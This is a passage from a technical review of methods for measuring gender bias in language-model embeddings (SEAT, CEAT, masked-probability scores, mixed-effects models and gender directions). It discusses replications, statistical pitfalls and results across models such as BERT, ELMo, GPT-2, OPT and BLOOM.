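They concluded that predictions reveal biases in BERT that cosine similarity misses. However, the two tests used different lists of gendered words. For the probability score, they replaced the original lists with six common words (*he*, *she*, *boys*, *girls*, *men* and *women*), because many of the original words made the templates ungrammatical. The cosine test kept the original lists, except for words missing from BERT's vocabulary. For science and arts, the two effect sizes for BERT differ by only 0.08, so the main difference there is in the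 significance test.

The same researchers also scored long lists of single attributes. BERT associated 88.5% of job titles, 84% of skills, 80% of positive personality traits and 79% of negative ones more strongly with *he* than with *she*. Because the figures for positive and negative traits are so close, correcting for the prior probably does not remove all of the model's preference for *he*, and a score of zero cannot safely be treated as neutral. Comparing two lists, such as career and family words, partly avoids this problem because any preference for *he* that the lists share cancels out.

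### The 2022 replication

In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) reran all three methods, along with CEAT, which draws natural sentences at random. They used ELMo, BERT-base, the small version of GPT-2, and the smallest versions of two newer decoders, OPT (125 million parameters) and BLOOM (560 million). Two of their eight word-list comparisons were on gender. One compared career and family words with male and female names, and the other compared occupations with male and female names.

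They found that the published ELMo scores for SEAT were wrong. The ELMo software takes a list of words, but the SEAT code passed it each sentence as a single string, so the software treated every character as a word. "This is John." was read as *T*, *h*, *i*, *s* and so on, and the sentence vector combined the vectors of those characters. Tan and Celis had built on the same code, so their word-level scores for ELMo had the same error.

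After correction, ELMo's career score rose from −0.38 to 1.38 in SEAT and from −0.10 to 1.41 in the word-level test, where its occupation score also rose from −0.27 to 1.21. ELMo went from seeming the least biased of the language models to having the most significant scores. Tan and Celis had suggested that ELMo scored low because it builds unfamiliar names from their characters, but that explanation is no longer needed. May and colleagues had also cited odd ELMo results as a reason to distrust SEAT. The correction removes that reason, but it doesn't affect the inconsistent maths and science results, which came from other models.

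The corrected gender scores were as follows.

| Comparison and method | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career, SEAT | 1.38 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Career, word-level test | 1.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Career, CEAT | 1.43 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Occupations, SEAT | 1.39 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.29 | −0.29 |
| Occupations, word-level test | 1.21 | 1.03 | 0.15 | 0.88 | −0.09 |
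| Occupations, CEAT | 1.22 | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

OPT has clear gender associations with both template methods, while BLOOM has almost none with any method. BLOOM's low scores don't show that it is free of gender stereotypes, because the test seems to detect very little of any kind in BLOOM. In the word-level test, its score for flowers and insects was only 0.16 and not significant, compared with 1.26 for OPT.

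The BERT scores are harder to explain. Husse and Spitz describe their sentence-level results as "slightly diverging" from the original ones, but for career and family they obtained 1.05 and list the original score as −0.34. They attribute the difference to a cleaned-up set of templates and variations in the model. Tan and Celis had reported −0.74 for the same version of BERT. The two papers from 2019 had also reported different career scores for other models, with 0.08 and −0.57 for BERT-large and 0.35 and 1.04 for GPT.

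The word-level scores for BERT were much closer to the originals, at 0.47 compared with 0.67 originally for careers, and 1.03 compared with 0.98 for occupations. This is evidence that the word-level test is the more reproducible of the two. But the replication also weakens the original argument for the word-level test, because the sentence vector now gives the higher career score. The claim that sentence vectors hide gender associations therefore depends more on the occupation scores. For GPT-2, the word-level career score fell from 0.39 to 0.12, which Husse and Spitz could attribute only to different templates or a different version of the model.

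Husse and Spitz had less success with the masked-probability score. Using the six common gendered words, they got a career score of 0.54, which was not significant, whereas Kurita and colleagues had reported 1.13. With the original first names, the score was 1.00. The probabilities of rare words could also be too small for the computer to represent, and the calculation then returned no number. Husse and Spitz therefore consider cosine-based tests more reliable, the opposite of what Kurita and colleagues had concluded.

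### Do the tests agree with one another?

If two tests measure the same thing, a comparison that scores high on one should also score high on the other. Husse and Spitz calculated the correlation between SEAT and the word-level test separately for each model.

| Model | Correlation between SEAT and the word-level test |
|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.84 |
| OPT | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.77 |
| BLOOM | 0.58 |
| BERT | −0.44 |

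The negative correlation for BERT surprised them, because the two tests differ only in which vector they use. But each correlation is based on only eight pairs of scores. Two of BERT's pairs come from comparisons of European American men's names with African American women's names, where SEAT gives about −0.5 and the word-level test about 1.4. Without those two pairs, the correlation is about +0.43. The two tests do disagree on BERT, but mostly in comparisons that combine race and gender.

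Correlations with the masked-probability score, which is available only for BERT, were weak. They were 0.23 for SEAT and −0.14 for the word-level test.

Delobelle and colleagues tested whether templates agree by drawing 20 random sets of ten occupations and scoring each set with SEAT, using one template at a time. If the templates added no meaning of their own, they should all rank the sets in roughly the same order. When the vector of BERT's opening marker represented the sentence, the correlations between templates were often very weak and sometimes negative. Even "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, produced scores with a slight negative correlation. The templates agreed better when the vector of the occupation word itself was used. Attention still carries information from the template into that vector, but apparently with less effect on the score.

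The researchers also measured how little meaning the templates carry. They used relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to compare BERT's predictions for the gap in "This is the ___" with its predictions in other templates. Most of the plain templates scored between 0.56 and 1.15, but "The ___ is a person" scored 2.35. Two sentences deliberately given more content, about an engineer and a nurse, scored 4.70 and 5.02. The plain templates therefore carry less meaning than ordinary sentences, but they are far from interchangeable.

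Unlike Husse and Spitz, they advise avoiding measures based on vectors and using predictions instead, together with tests on the task the model will perform. They make one exception, for the word-level test, because it correlated strongly with a measure of gender gaps in predicting occupations from biographies. That comparison covered only five models, so it is weak evidence.

### Word pieces, names and sentences

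When a tokenizer splits an occupation or a first name into pieces, the word-level test needs a rule for getting one vector from the pieces. Husse and Spitz report that Tan and Celis used the last piece, while Delobelle and colleagues report that they used the first. The replication used the average and concludes that the choice doesn't seem to affect the detected biases.

The detailed scores for occupations contradict this conclusion for at least one model.

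| Model | First piece | Last piece | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| OPT | 0.13 | 1.23 | 0.88 |
| BLOOM | 0.00 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

In OPT, using the first piece of a word gives almost no association, while using the last piece gives a very strong one. This is probably because a decoder cannot attend to later tokens. If a tokenizer splits *housekeeper* into *house* and *keeper*, a decoder computes the vector of *house* without any information from *keeper*, whereas in BERT each piece can reflect the whole word. The last piece is therefore the safer choice for a decoder. The career scores vary less, from 0.85 to 1.02 in OPT, probably because *John*, *Amy* and *office* are common enough that the tokenizer doesn't split them.

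How a study represents men and women also matters. Husse and Spitz compared first names with terms such as *man*, *woman*, *he* and *she*. They also replaced the templates with Reddit comments that contain the word. The table gives their word-level scores.

| Comparison and setup | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career: names in templates | 1.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Career: terms in templates | 0.46 | 0.18 | −0.28 | 0.27 |
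| Career: names in Reddit comments | 1.61 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Occupations: names in templates | 1.21 | 1.03 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Occupations: terms in templates | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 1.21 |
| Occupations: names in Reddit comments | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.78 |

They recommend measuring gender with terms rather than names because names also suggest a person's age, ethnicity and religion, and because, they say, the two give comparable results. The results are roughly comparable for occupations, but for careers, switching from names to terms cuts the scores for ELMo, BERT and OPT by 60% to 75%. Part of what the career test measures may therefore be specific to names like *Kevin* and *Donna* rather than to men and women in general.

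Reddit comments raised some word-level scores and lowered others, but had a larger and more consistent effect on sentence vectors. OPT's occupation score in SEAT fell from 1.29 to 0.16, as one might expect when the sentence contains much more than a name or a job. Reddit comments also produced more significant results, which Husse and Spitz attribute to the richer content of real text. Sample size is a simpler explanation. Husse and Spitz used 1,000 comments per word, so a list of eight names yields 8,000 vectors. If the permutation test treats them all as independent, even an effect size of 0.04 is significant.

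Small changes to the wording of templates can also change other measures of bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) edited the templates from earlier studies by hand without changing their meaning. Across four tasks, the changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase.

### Separating gender from the template

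Averaging over templates hides this variation. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, instead include it in a statistical model. They start from Kurita's association score $a$ for each sentence and fit a mixed-effects model:

$$a=\beta_0+\beta\,g+u_{\text{template}}+v_{\text{word}}+\varepsilon$$

The variable $g$ is 1 for a male word and 0 for a female word, so $\beta$ is the average gender difference. The terms $u$ and $v$ account for some templates and some occupations or traits having higher or lower scores overall, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. Sentences to which the language model assigns higher probability get more weight. The researchers also report the share of the variation in scores that gender explains ($R^2$), because a difference can be statistically significant but tiny compared with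 other effects on the score.

They applied this model to two earlier template studies of BERT-base. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) covered 60 occupations, and Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) covered 104 gender-neutral nouns such as *chef* and *patient*. Positive scores mean a stronger association with men.

| Words | Original score | Mixed-effects score | Share explained by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
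| Mostly male occupations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Mostly female occupations | −1.18 | −0.83 | 24% |
| Balanced occupations | 0.40 | 0.41 | 13% |
| 104 neutral nouns | 0.35 | 0.40 | 6% |

Every result kept the same direction, and only the score for mostly female occupations changed much. The original findings were therefore not an artifact of simple averaging. Balanced occupations and neutral nouns have nearly the same score, but the last column shows that gender explains about twice as much of the variation for the occupations.

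In the same paper, the choice of template greatly changed the measured bias. The researchers tested BERT-large on positive personality and character traits, using some sentences without the word *personality*, such as "my father is a cautious person," and some with it, such as "my father possesses a cautious personality." For traits related to emotional stability, the sentences without *personality* gave a score of 2.50 in favour of men, and those with it gave 0.28. The combined score was 1.01. Across all nine groups of traits, the sentences with *personality* showed no meaningful bias.

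The mixed-effects model assumes that the gap between men and women is the same in every template, but here the gap differs by a factor of nine. The term $u$ only allows a template to raise or lower the scores for both genders together. As a result, the combined score of 1.01 describes neither kind of sentence well, and a different mix of templates would have changed it. A model that let the gender gap vary by template would represent this uncertainty better, although six templates provide little data for estimating that variation.

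Mixed-effects models could also correct SEAT's inflated significance by treating the eight sentences about John as repeated measurements of one name. Shrestha and colleagues did not try this, because they worked with predictions rather than vectors.

The researchers ran a small trial on a newer decoder, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Because it doesn't fill in masked words, they compared how improbable the whole sentence was with a male word and with a female word. The differences were between 0.04 and 0.09, which they classed as no bias. The trial covered only positive traits, such as *calm* and *generous*, so it doesn't show whether Llama associates occupations with gender.

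### Use on newer models

Researchers still run these tests in 2025 and 2026, often on embedding models, which developers train to turn a whole text into one vector for search or matching. Comparing sentence vectors makes more sense for these models than it did for BERT, because the sentence vector is what the software uses. In 2019, all three models built to produce sentence vectors already had significant career scores in SEAT.

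*Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) presents a model for matching people, skills and jobs. Its developers ran SEAT on this model and the model it was built from, and found significant gender associations in both, for career and family words and for engineering and the arts. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) reports a similar test of a multilingual sentence model. The effect size was 0.94 in English and 0.93 in Hindi for gender-stereotyped adjectives and verbs in templates like "This is ___".

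*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to 40 synthetic job postings, using two recent embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. Half of the postings used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities like assertiveness, and half used "communal" language, which stresses qualities like caring for others. The agentic postings lay closer to male words than the communal ones did, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. The researchers describe these scores as indirect evidence because their main experiments tested how chat models, rather than these embedding models, treat job applicants.

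For ordinary language models, whoever runs the test still chooses the vector. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for measuring and reducing bias, includes WEAT but leaves users to write the code that extracts a word's vector. Two people could run it on the same model with the same word lists and get career scores with opposite signs, as researchers did when they tested BERT-base in 2019.

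## How much does the score change with the surrounding text?

The same model and word lists can give very different scores when the surrounding sentences change. In BERT, the association of male and female names with career and family words had an effect size of 0.92 with one sample of Reddit comments and 0.41 with another. Guo and Caliskan (2020) reported both figures in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, where they introduced the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT).

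They objected to templates because a template study covers only the contexts the researchers happened to choose. When they had BERT complete "Men excel in ___" and "Women excel in ___", it filled in *science* for men and *sports* for women. But it filled in *wit* for both "The man is known for his ___" and "The woman is known for her ___". CEAT replaces the templates with a large random sample of natural sentences.

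### From Reddit comments to a pooled score

Guo and Caliskan searched 500 million Reddit comments from 2014 and collected those that contain a word from the WEAT lists. According to Husse and Spitz, Guo and Caliskan kept only four words on either side of the WEAT word. The context in CEAT is therefore at most eight words long, and in GPT-2 only the four words on the left can affect the vector.

The language model then computes a vector for the word in each excerpt. For BERT, GPT and GPT-2, Guo and Caliskan used only the top layer of twelve, and if the tokenizer had split a word, they used the vector for its last piece. For ELMo, they added together the vectors from its layers.

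The career test has 32 words. In each draw, the software picks one vector at random for every word, so the vector for *John* might come from a comment about football and the vector for *salary* from one about rent. It then computes $d$ from the 32 vectors as in WEAT. The software makes 10,000 draws. Even if each word appeared in only two comments, there would be about 4.3 billion possible combinations, so the draws are a small sample.

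To pool the 10,000 values, Guo and Caliskan borrowed a random-effects model from meta-analysis, the set of methods that researchers use to combine the results of separate studies. The model allows the true effect to differ from study to study, and here each draw counts as a study. The result is the combined effect size (CES), a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{CES}=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,d_i}{\sum_i v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

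$V_i$ should represent the uncertainty within draw $i$, and $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ the extra variation from one draw to the next. To estimate the second quantity, the method sets $W_i=1/V_i$ and measures how far the draws scatter around their weighted mean $\bar d$:

$$Q=\sum_i W_i\,(d_i-\bar d)^2,\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{between}}=\frac{Q-(N-1)}{\sum_i W_i-\sum_i W_i^2/\sum_i W_i}$$

$N$ is the number of draws, and a negative result counts as zero. The standard error of the CES is $1/\sqrt{\sum_i v_i}$. To get a p-value, the researchers divide the CES by its standard error and compare the result with a standard normal distribution. They use a two-sided test because some scores are negative.

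### The gender results

Guo and Caliskan ran each test twice. In the "random" version, every model got its own sample of sentences. In the "shared" version, all four models got the same sentences, which makes the comparison between models fairer.

| Comparison | Sentences | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | random | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Career and family | shared | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
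| Maths and arts | random | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Maths and arts | shared | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Science and arts | random | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Science and arts | shared | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

The career test gave the highest scores in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Similarly, *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) reports that only the career test detected a bias in RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. The test's pooled score was close to 0.5.

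BERT changed most between the two versions. Its career and maths scores fell by at least half, and its science score went from −0.07 to 0.17. The two science scores support opposite conclusions about the same model, yet both have p-values below 10⁻³⁰.

Random and shared sentences give roughly similar scores for the other three models but not for BERT, although Guo and Caliskan describe the scores as similar. Chance in the random draws probably doesn't explain BERT's difference, because repeating the random version with only 1,000 draws gave BERT a career score of 0.91. The two sets of sentences probably differ in some systematic way that affects BERT more than the other models.

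Later results for GPT-2 also differ. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.33, −0.14 and −0.04 on the three tests, almost the same as the shared-sentence results. Husse and Spitz drew their own sample of Reddit comments and got 0.03 on the career test.

Gupta and colleagues also tested two versions of DistilGPT-2, a compressed, six-layer copy of GPT-2: the public version and one they had trained themselves on less text. The public version scored 0.58 on the career test and 0.11 on the maths test, while their own version scored 0.31 on both. So two models with the same design can differ by 0.2 or 0.3, and in opposite directions on different tests.

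### What the spread of scores adds

A pooled score of 0.4 could mean that nearly every draw gives about 0.4, or that some draws show a strong stereotype and others reverse it. CEAT keeps all 10,000 values, so a researcher can tell these cases apart. If the draws follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a mean of 0.41 implies that about one draw in five contradicts the stereotype, and a mean of 0.92 implies that about one in thirty does.

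Guo and Caliskan found that the values varied most in GPT-2, followed by GPT, BERT and ELMo. They argue that earlier template scores, such as those of Tan and Celis, are single points from the distributions of these values. This could help explain why template studies of the same model disagreed, although a programming error and differences in method also contributed.

The spread doesn't show which contexts strengthen a stereotype, however, because each draw mixes 32 unrelated comments. A draw that scores 1.5 doesn't represent any particular kind of text. To find out whether comments about work produce stronger associations than comments about sport, for example, a researcher would have to sort the comments by topic and run the test on each group.

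### What a negative score can mean

Taken literally, GPT-2's score of −0.16 for science and arts means that science words lie closer to female terms than arts words do. Guo and Caliskan suggest that negative scores arise when the words tend to appear in contexts that go against the stereotype. Husse and Spitz say it is unclear whether a negative score reflects such contexts or a reversed bias in the model itself.

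GPT-2's gender score of −0.16 could also be a measurement error. One control test checks whether musical instruments are associated with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones. ELMo scored 1.56, GPT 1.12 and BERT 0.94, but GPT-2 scored −0.27, again with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. GPT-2 learned from ordinary web text, which is unlikely to present weapons as more pleasant than instruments. If the test gets the direction wrong here, the gender score is poor evidence that GPT-2 associates science with women.

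One possible cause is the geometry of GPT-2's top layer, where even unrelated words have very similar vectors.

### Why almost every result is significant

All 24 gender scores in the table are statistically significant, including the −0.01. This follows largely from the number of draws. If the values of $d$ have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of their average is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of draws. A pooled score of 0.02, which is negligible by any convention, would then give these p-values:

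| Draws | Standard error | p-value for a score of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00006 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

The assumed standard deviation is realistic, and may be low for GPT-2. With 1,000 draws on a test about diseases, GPT-2 had a pooled score of 0.04 and a p-value of 0.04, which implies a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8.

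When Guo and Caliskan repeated their tests with 1,000 draws, the scores changed by less than 0.1, but five results lost their significance. One was GPT-2's maths score, which went from −0.01 with a p-value below 0.01 to 0.00 with a p-value of 0.81. For borderline cases, they recommend adding draws in steps of 500, but any score that isn't exactly zero will become significant with enough draws. Gupta and colleagues left p-values out of their CEAT results because a p-value does not indicate the size of a bias.

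A meta-analysis combines studies of different people, but all 10,000 draws in CEAT use the same 32 words. More comments about John and Amy make the score for those names more precise but provide no information about names outside the list, such as Peter and Emily.

With eight words per list, the usual standard error of $d$ is about 0.5, and adding sentences reduces only the part of that error that comes from the sentences. If half of the variance in the associations came from the words and half from the sentences, even unlimited sentences would leave a standard error of about 0.35 (0.5 times the square root of one half). BERT's career score of 0.92 would then be 2.6 standard errors above zero, and its score of 0.41 would be only 1.2 above. ELMo's career association would remain convincing, but most of the smaller scores in the table would not.

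Guo and Caliskan's supplementary results show how much the names affect the score. They ran the career test with random sentences and three other sets of twelve male and twelve female names.

| Names in the career test, 1,000 draws | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original WEAT names | 1.28 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| White American names | 1.15 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Black American names | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
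| Mexican American names | 1.11 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Most of the original names are also common among White Americans, yet replacing them with the other White American names lowered BERT's score by 0.18 and raised GPT's by 0.13. Both changes are many times the standard error of about 0.016 expected from 1,000 draws. The differences between ethnic groups are harder to interpret, because a model could have different gender associations for each group. All sixteen scores are positive, which is better evidence of a career stereotype than any of the p-values.

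The score also depends on the other pair of word lists. In *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) ran CEAT on BERT with the names of Black and White Americans. The effect was small with words for pleasantness and medium with words for warmth or for competence.

### An error in the weights

The formula for the weights contains a separate mistake. Guo and Caliskan define $V_i$ as the squared standard deviation of the words' associations, which are differences between cosines, but a random-effects model requires the variance of $d$. In the earlier example with *engineer*, *physicist*, *nurse* and *dancer*, the squared standard deviation is about 0.01, while the usual variance of $d$ with eight words per list is about 0.25.

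$d$ and $V_i$ aren't on the same scale. Dividing every cosine by ten would leave $d$ unchanged but make $V_i$ a hundred times smaller.

The mistake probably has little effect on the pooled scores. If $V_i$ is the same in every draw and smaller than the variance of $d$ across draws, the formula for $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ reduces to that variance minus $V_i$. The weights add $V_i$ back, so it cancels. Every draw then gets the same weight, the CES is the plain average of the 10,000 values, and the standard error is the one in the table of p-values above.

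Because $V_i$ is so small, the estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is too high. Nearly all the variation between draws counts as a real effect of context, including variation that comes from using a single vector for each word.

### Do more contextual models have less bias?

Guo and Caliskan found the most bias in ELMo, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. Ethayarajh had found that a word's vector changes least from sentence to sentence in ELMo and most in GPT-2, with BERT in between. Guo and Caliskan therefore suggest that the more a model adapts a word's vector to its context, the weaker its general stereotypes are.

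Their gender results fit this ranking only loosely. GPT-2 scored higher than GPT on the career test, and GPT scored higher than BERT on the science test. The models also differ in their training data, which was news for ELMo, books for GPT, books and Wikipedia for BERT, and web pages for GPT-2. ELMo's vectors include its lower layers, which tend to vary less with context, while the other three models' vectors come only from the top layer.

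The way the effect size is calculated could also produce this pattern. If two long lists of words have a gap of 0.18 between their mean associations and a standard deviation of 0.02 within each list, $d$ is 1.95. If the sentence then shifts each word's association up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average gap is still 0.18, but the denominator of $d$ grows and $d$ falls to about 1.32. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.30, $d$ falls to about 0.57. A more contextual model can therefore get a lower score even if its average gender association is just as strong.

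Results from Husse and Spitz are consistent with this explanation. Their word-level test on Reddit comments compares each vector with the average of thousands of others, which cancels out much of the random variation. CEAT compares each vector with only eight from each list. On the career test, BERT scored 0.63 with the word-level test and 0.35 with CEAT, and OPT scored 0.53 and 0.26. Part of the difference may come from excerpt length, since Husse and Spitz shortened comments for CEAT.

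They also tested newer models for the suggested link between the scores and how contextual the models were, and found none. OPT is a decoder of about the same size as GPT-2, but its CEAT scores were close to BERT's, and BLOOM's gender scores were almost exactly zero. Results from five small models can't rule out a weaker trend, but they don't support the idea that newer designs steadily reduce bias.

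Husse and Spitz also ran CEAT with template sentences in place of Reddit comments, which changed the ranking of the models.

| Comparison and sentences | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career, templates | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Career, Reddit | 1.43 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Occupations, templates | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Occupations, Reddit | 1.22 | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

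On both tests, OPT has the strongest gender associations in templates, while ELMo has by far the strongest in Reddit comments. Random variation from varied sentences could explain why OPT and GPT-2 score lower on Reddit comments, but not why ELMo's scores doubled. A claim that one model is more biased than another therefore needs to specify the kind of text.

Husse and Spitz note that Reddit's users are mostly young, male and American, and they recommend repeating the tests with text from other sources, such as news reports and parliamentary debates.

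### Context in work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies use CEAT to examine text a model has written rather than the model's own vectors. In *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI-written lessons for training tutors and tested whether GPT-4o could choose the word lists in place of human annotators. In four lessons, the scores ranged from −0.17 to 0.23 with the annotators' lists and from −0.17 to 0.24 with GPT-4o's. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.993, though four lessons are very few for such a calculation.

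*Invisible Influences* (Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues, 2026) reports association scores for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3n. But the paper lists RoBERTa as the source of its contextual embeddings, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the internal vectors of GPT-4o and Claude. The scores therefore seem to reflect how RoBERTa represents the text. GPT-4o's score of −0.50 on a comparison that combines gender, race and public health is not evidence about its internal vectors.

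Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to separate grammatical gender from social associations in Spanish and French, where every noun has a grammatical gender. The Spanish word *luna* (moon), for example, is grammatically feminine, but writers also often describe the moon as soft or emotional. Using about 6,000 nouns per language, they compared short templates with sentences from Wikipedia. The templates isolated grammatical gender better, because natural sentences also contain information about topics and common word combinations.

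In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each test sentence described "a person" with twelve attributes, including gender, race and age. The researchers swapped one attribute at a time for its opposite and measured how far the vector of *person* moved along a line from unpleasant to pleasant words. Because the rest of the sentence stayed the same, they could trace a shift to that attribute, which is not possible with CEAT's random sentences.

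They then had each model judge the sentence and reconsider its answer. When the prompt warned against stereotypes, the variation in pleasantness across all the sentences fell by 84% to 89% on average, depending on the wording. Without the warning, it still fell by 69%, so the warning accounts for only part of the drop. These figures combine all twelve attributes, and the associations for some social categories became stronger after the model reconsidered.

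## How is a gender direction found, and where do first names fall on it?

A gender direction is the line along which male and female words separate. Researchers can estimate it from the first principal component of a set of word pairs, the difference between the male and female averages, or the weights of a classifier. These methods don't always produce the same line. Once researchers have a line, they can compute any word's position on it, called its projection, with a single dot product.

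### From word pairs to a line

The simplest gender direction is the vector of *she* minus the vector of *he*. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) projected occupations onto this direction, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* lay furthest towards *she*, while *maestro*, *skipper* and *architect* were among those furthest towards *he*. The occupations' positions correlated at 0.51 with stereotype ratings from US crowd workers, and at 0.81 with the positions of the same words in GloVe.

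A single pair can be misleading because words have several uses. *Man* is also a verb and an exclamation, and *grandfather* can mean to exempt someone from a new rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, from *she* and *he* to *gal* and *guy*. To check the pairs, they collected 100 words that crowd workers considered male or female by definition and, for each pair, counted how many of the words lay closer to the correct member. *She* and *he* classified 92% of the words correctly, but *Mary* and *John* only 75%.

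Principal component analysis combines the pairs by finding the line along which a set of vectors varies most. For each pair $x_j$ and $y_j$, the researcher subtracts the midpoint $\mu_j$ from both vectors. This removes what the two words share, such as parenthood in *mother* and *father*, and leaves two arrows of equal length that point in opposite directions. The gender direction $g$ is the vector of length 1 along which all these arrows extend furthest, measured by the sum of their squared projections:

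$$g=\arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\sum_j\left[\big(u\cdot(x_j-\mu_j)\big)^2+\big(u\cdot(y_j-\mu_j)\big)^2\right]$$

In the invented two-dimensional space, *he* is at (4, 1), *she* at (1, 4), *man* at (5, 2) and *woman* at (3, 5). The female-minus-male differences are (−3, 3) and (−2, 3), which are nearly parallel. Their first principal component is (−0.646, 0.763) and accounts for 99% of the variation. *Nurse*, at (2, 3), projects to 1.00, on the female side, and *engineer*, at (4, 2), projects to −1.06. RIPA with several pairs is the same calculation, apart from the choice of sign.

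Real pairs are less parallel, but in word2vec one component still accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. With ten random vectors, the variation was spread much more evenly across the components.

A word at zero on this line is not necessarily gender-neutral. In word2vec, *female* and *male* both lie on the female side, with *female* further from zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that this is because writers often specify *male* where they would otherwise expect a woman, as in "male nurse". Comparing words' positions on the line is therefore safer than saying which side of zero a word falls on.

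### A score for a whole vocabulary

The same researchers defined a score named direct bias, which averages the cosine similarities between the gender direction and a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

The absolute value keeps male and female associations from canceling out. The exponent $c$ sets how strict the measure is. With $c=1$, each word counts in proportion to the size of its cosine, and with $c=0$, any overlap with the direction counts in full.

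For 327 occupations in word2vec, the score with $c=1$ was 0.08, and Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But random vectors with 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed direction, so 0.08 is less than twice the value expected by chance. The match with the crowd workers' ratings is better evidence that the projections reflect stereotypes. The chance value also falls as the number of dimensions grows, to about 0.012 for 4,096, so a lower score in a larger model doesn't necessarily mean less bias.

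### Directions from averages and classifiers

A second method subtracts the average vector of male examples from the average vector of female examples. It needs no matched pairs, so the examples can be whole sentences.

A linear classifier instead learns a weight for each number in the vector, so that the weighted sum is high for female examples and low for male ones. These weights are the gender direction. Unlike an average, a classifier gives more weight to the numbers that separate the groups most reliably, even if the groups differ very little on them.

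Suppose the average female and male vectors differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, but within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01. The difference between the averages points along (1, 1). If the coordinates vary independently, linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives the direction (1, 100). A word that differs from others mainly in the first coordinate would be far from them along (1, 1) but close to them along (1, 100).

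Classifiers also need to be tested on examples they weren't trained on. Nine word pairs provide only 18 vectors, and in a space with thousands of dimensions a classifier can nearly always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random.

The best method depends on the purpose. Xiao and Li compared methods for finding a grammatical gender direction in Spanish and French. They wanted removing the direction to reduce the grammatical gender of ordinary nouns but preserve the gender of occupation words. The difference between averages balanced these two goals best, followed by two kinds of classifier, and linear discriminant analysis did worst.

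A classifier can also find information that the model doesn't use. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports a test on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, using prompts signed with a male or female first name. Classifiers predicted the name's gender no better than chance at layer 0 and with 71.7% accuracy at layer 5, but the names had no effect on the model's outputs.

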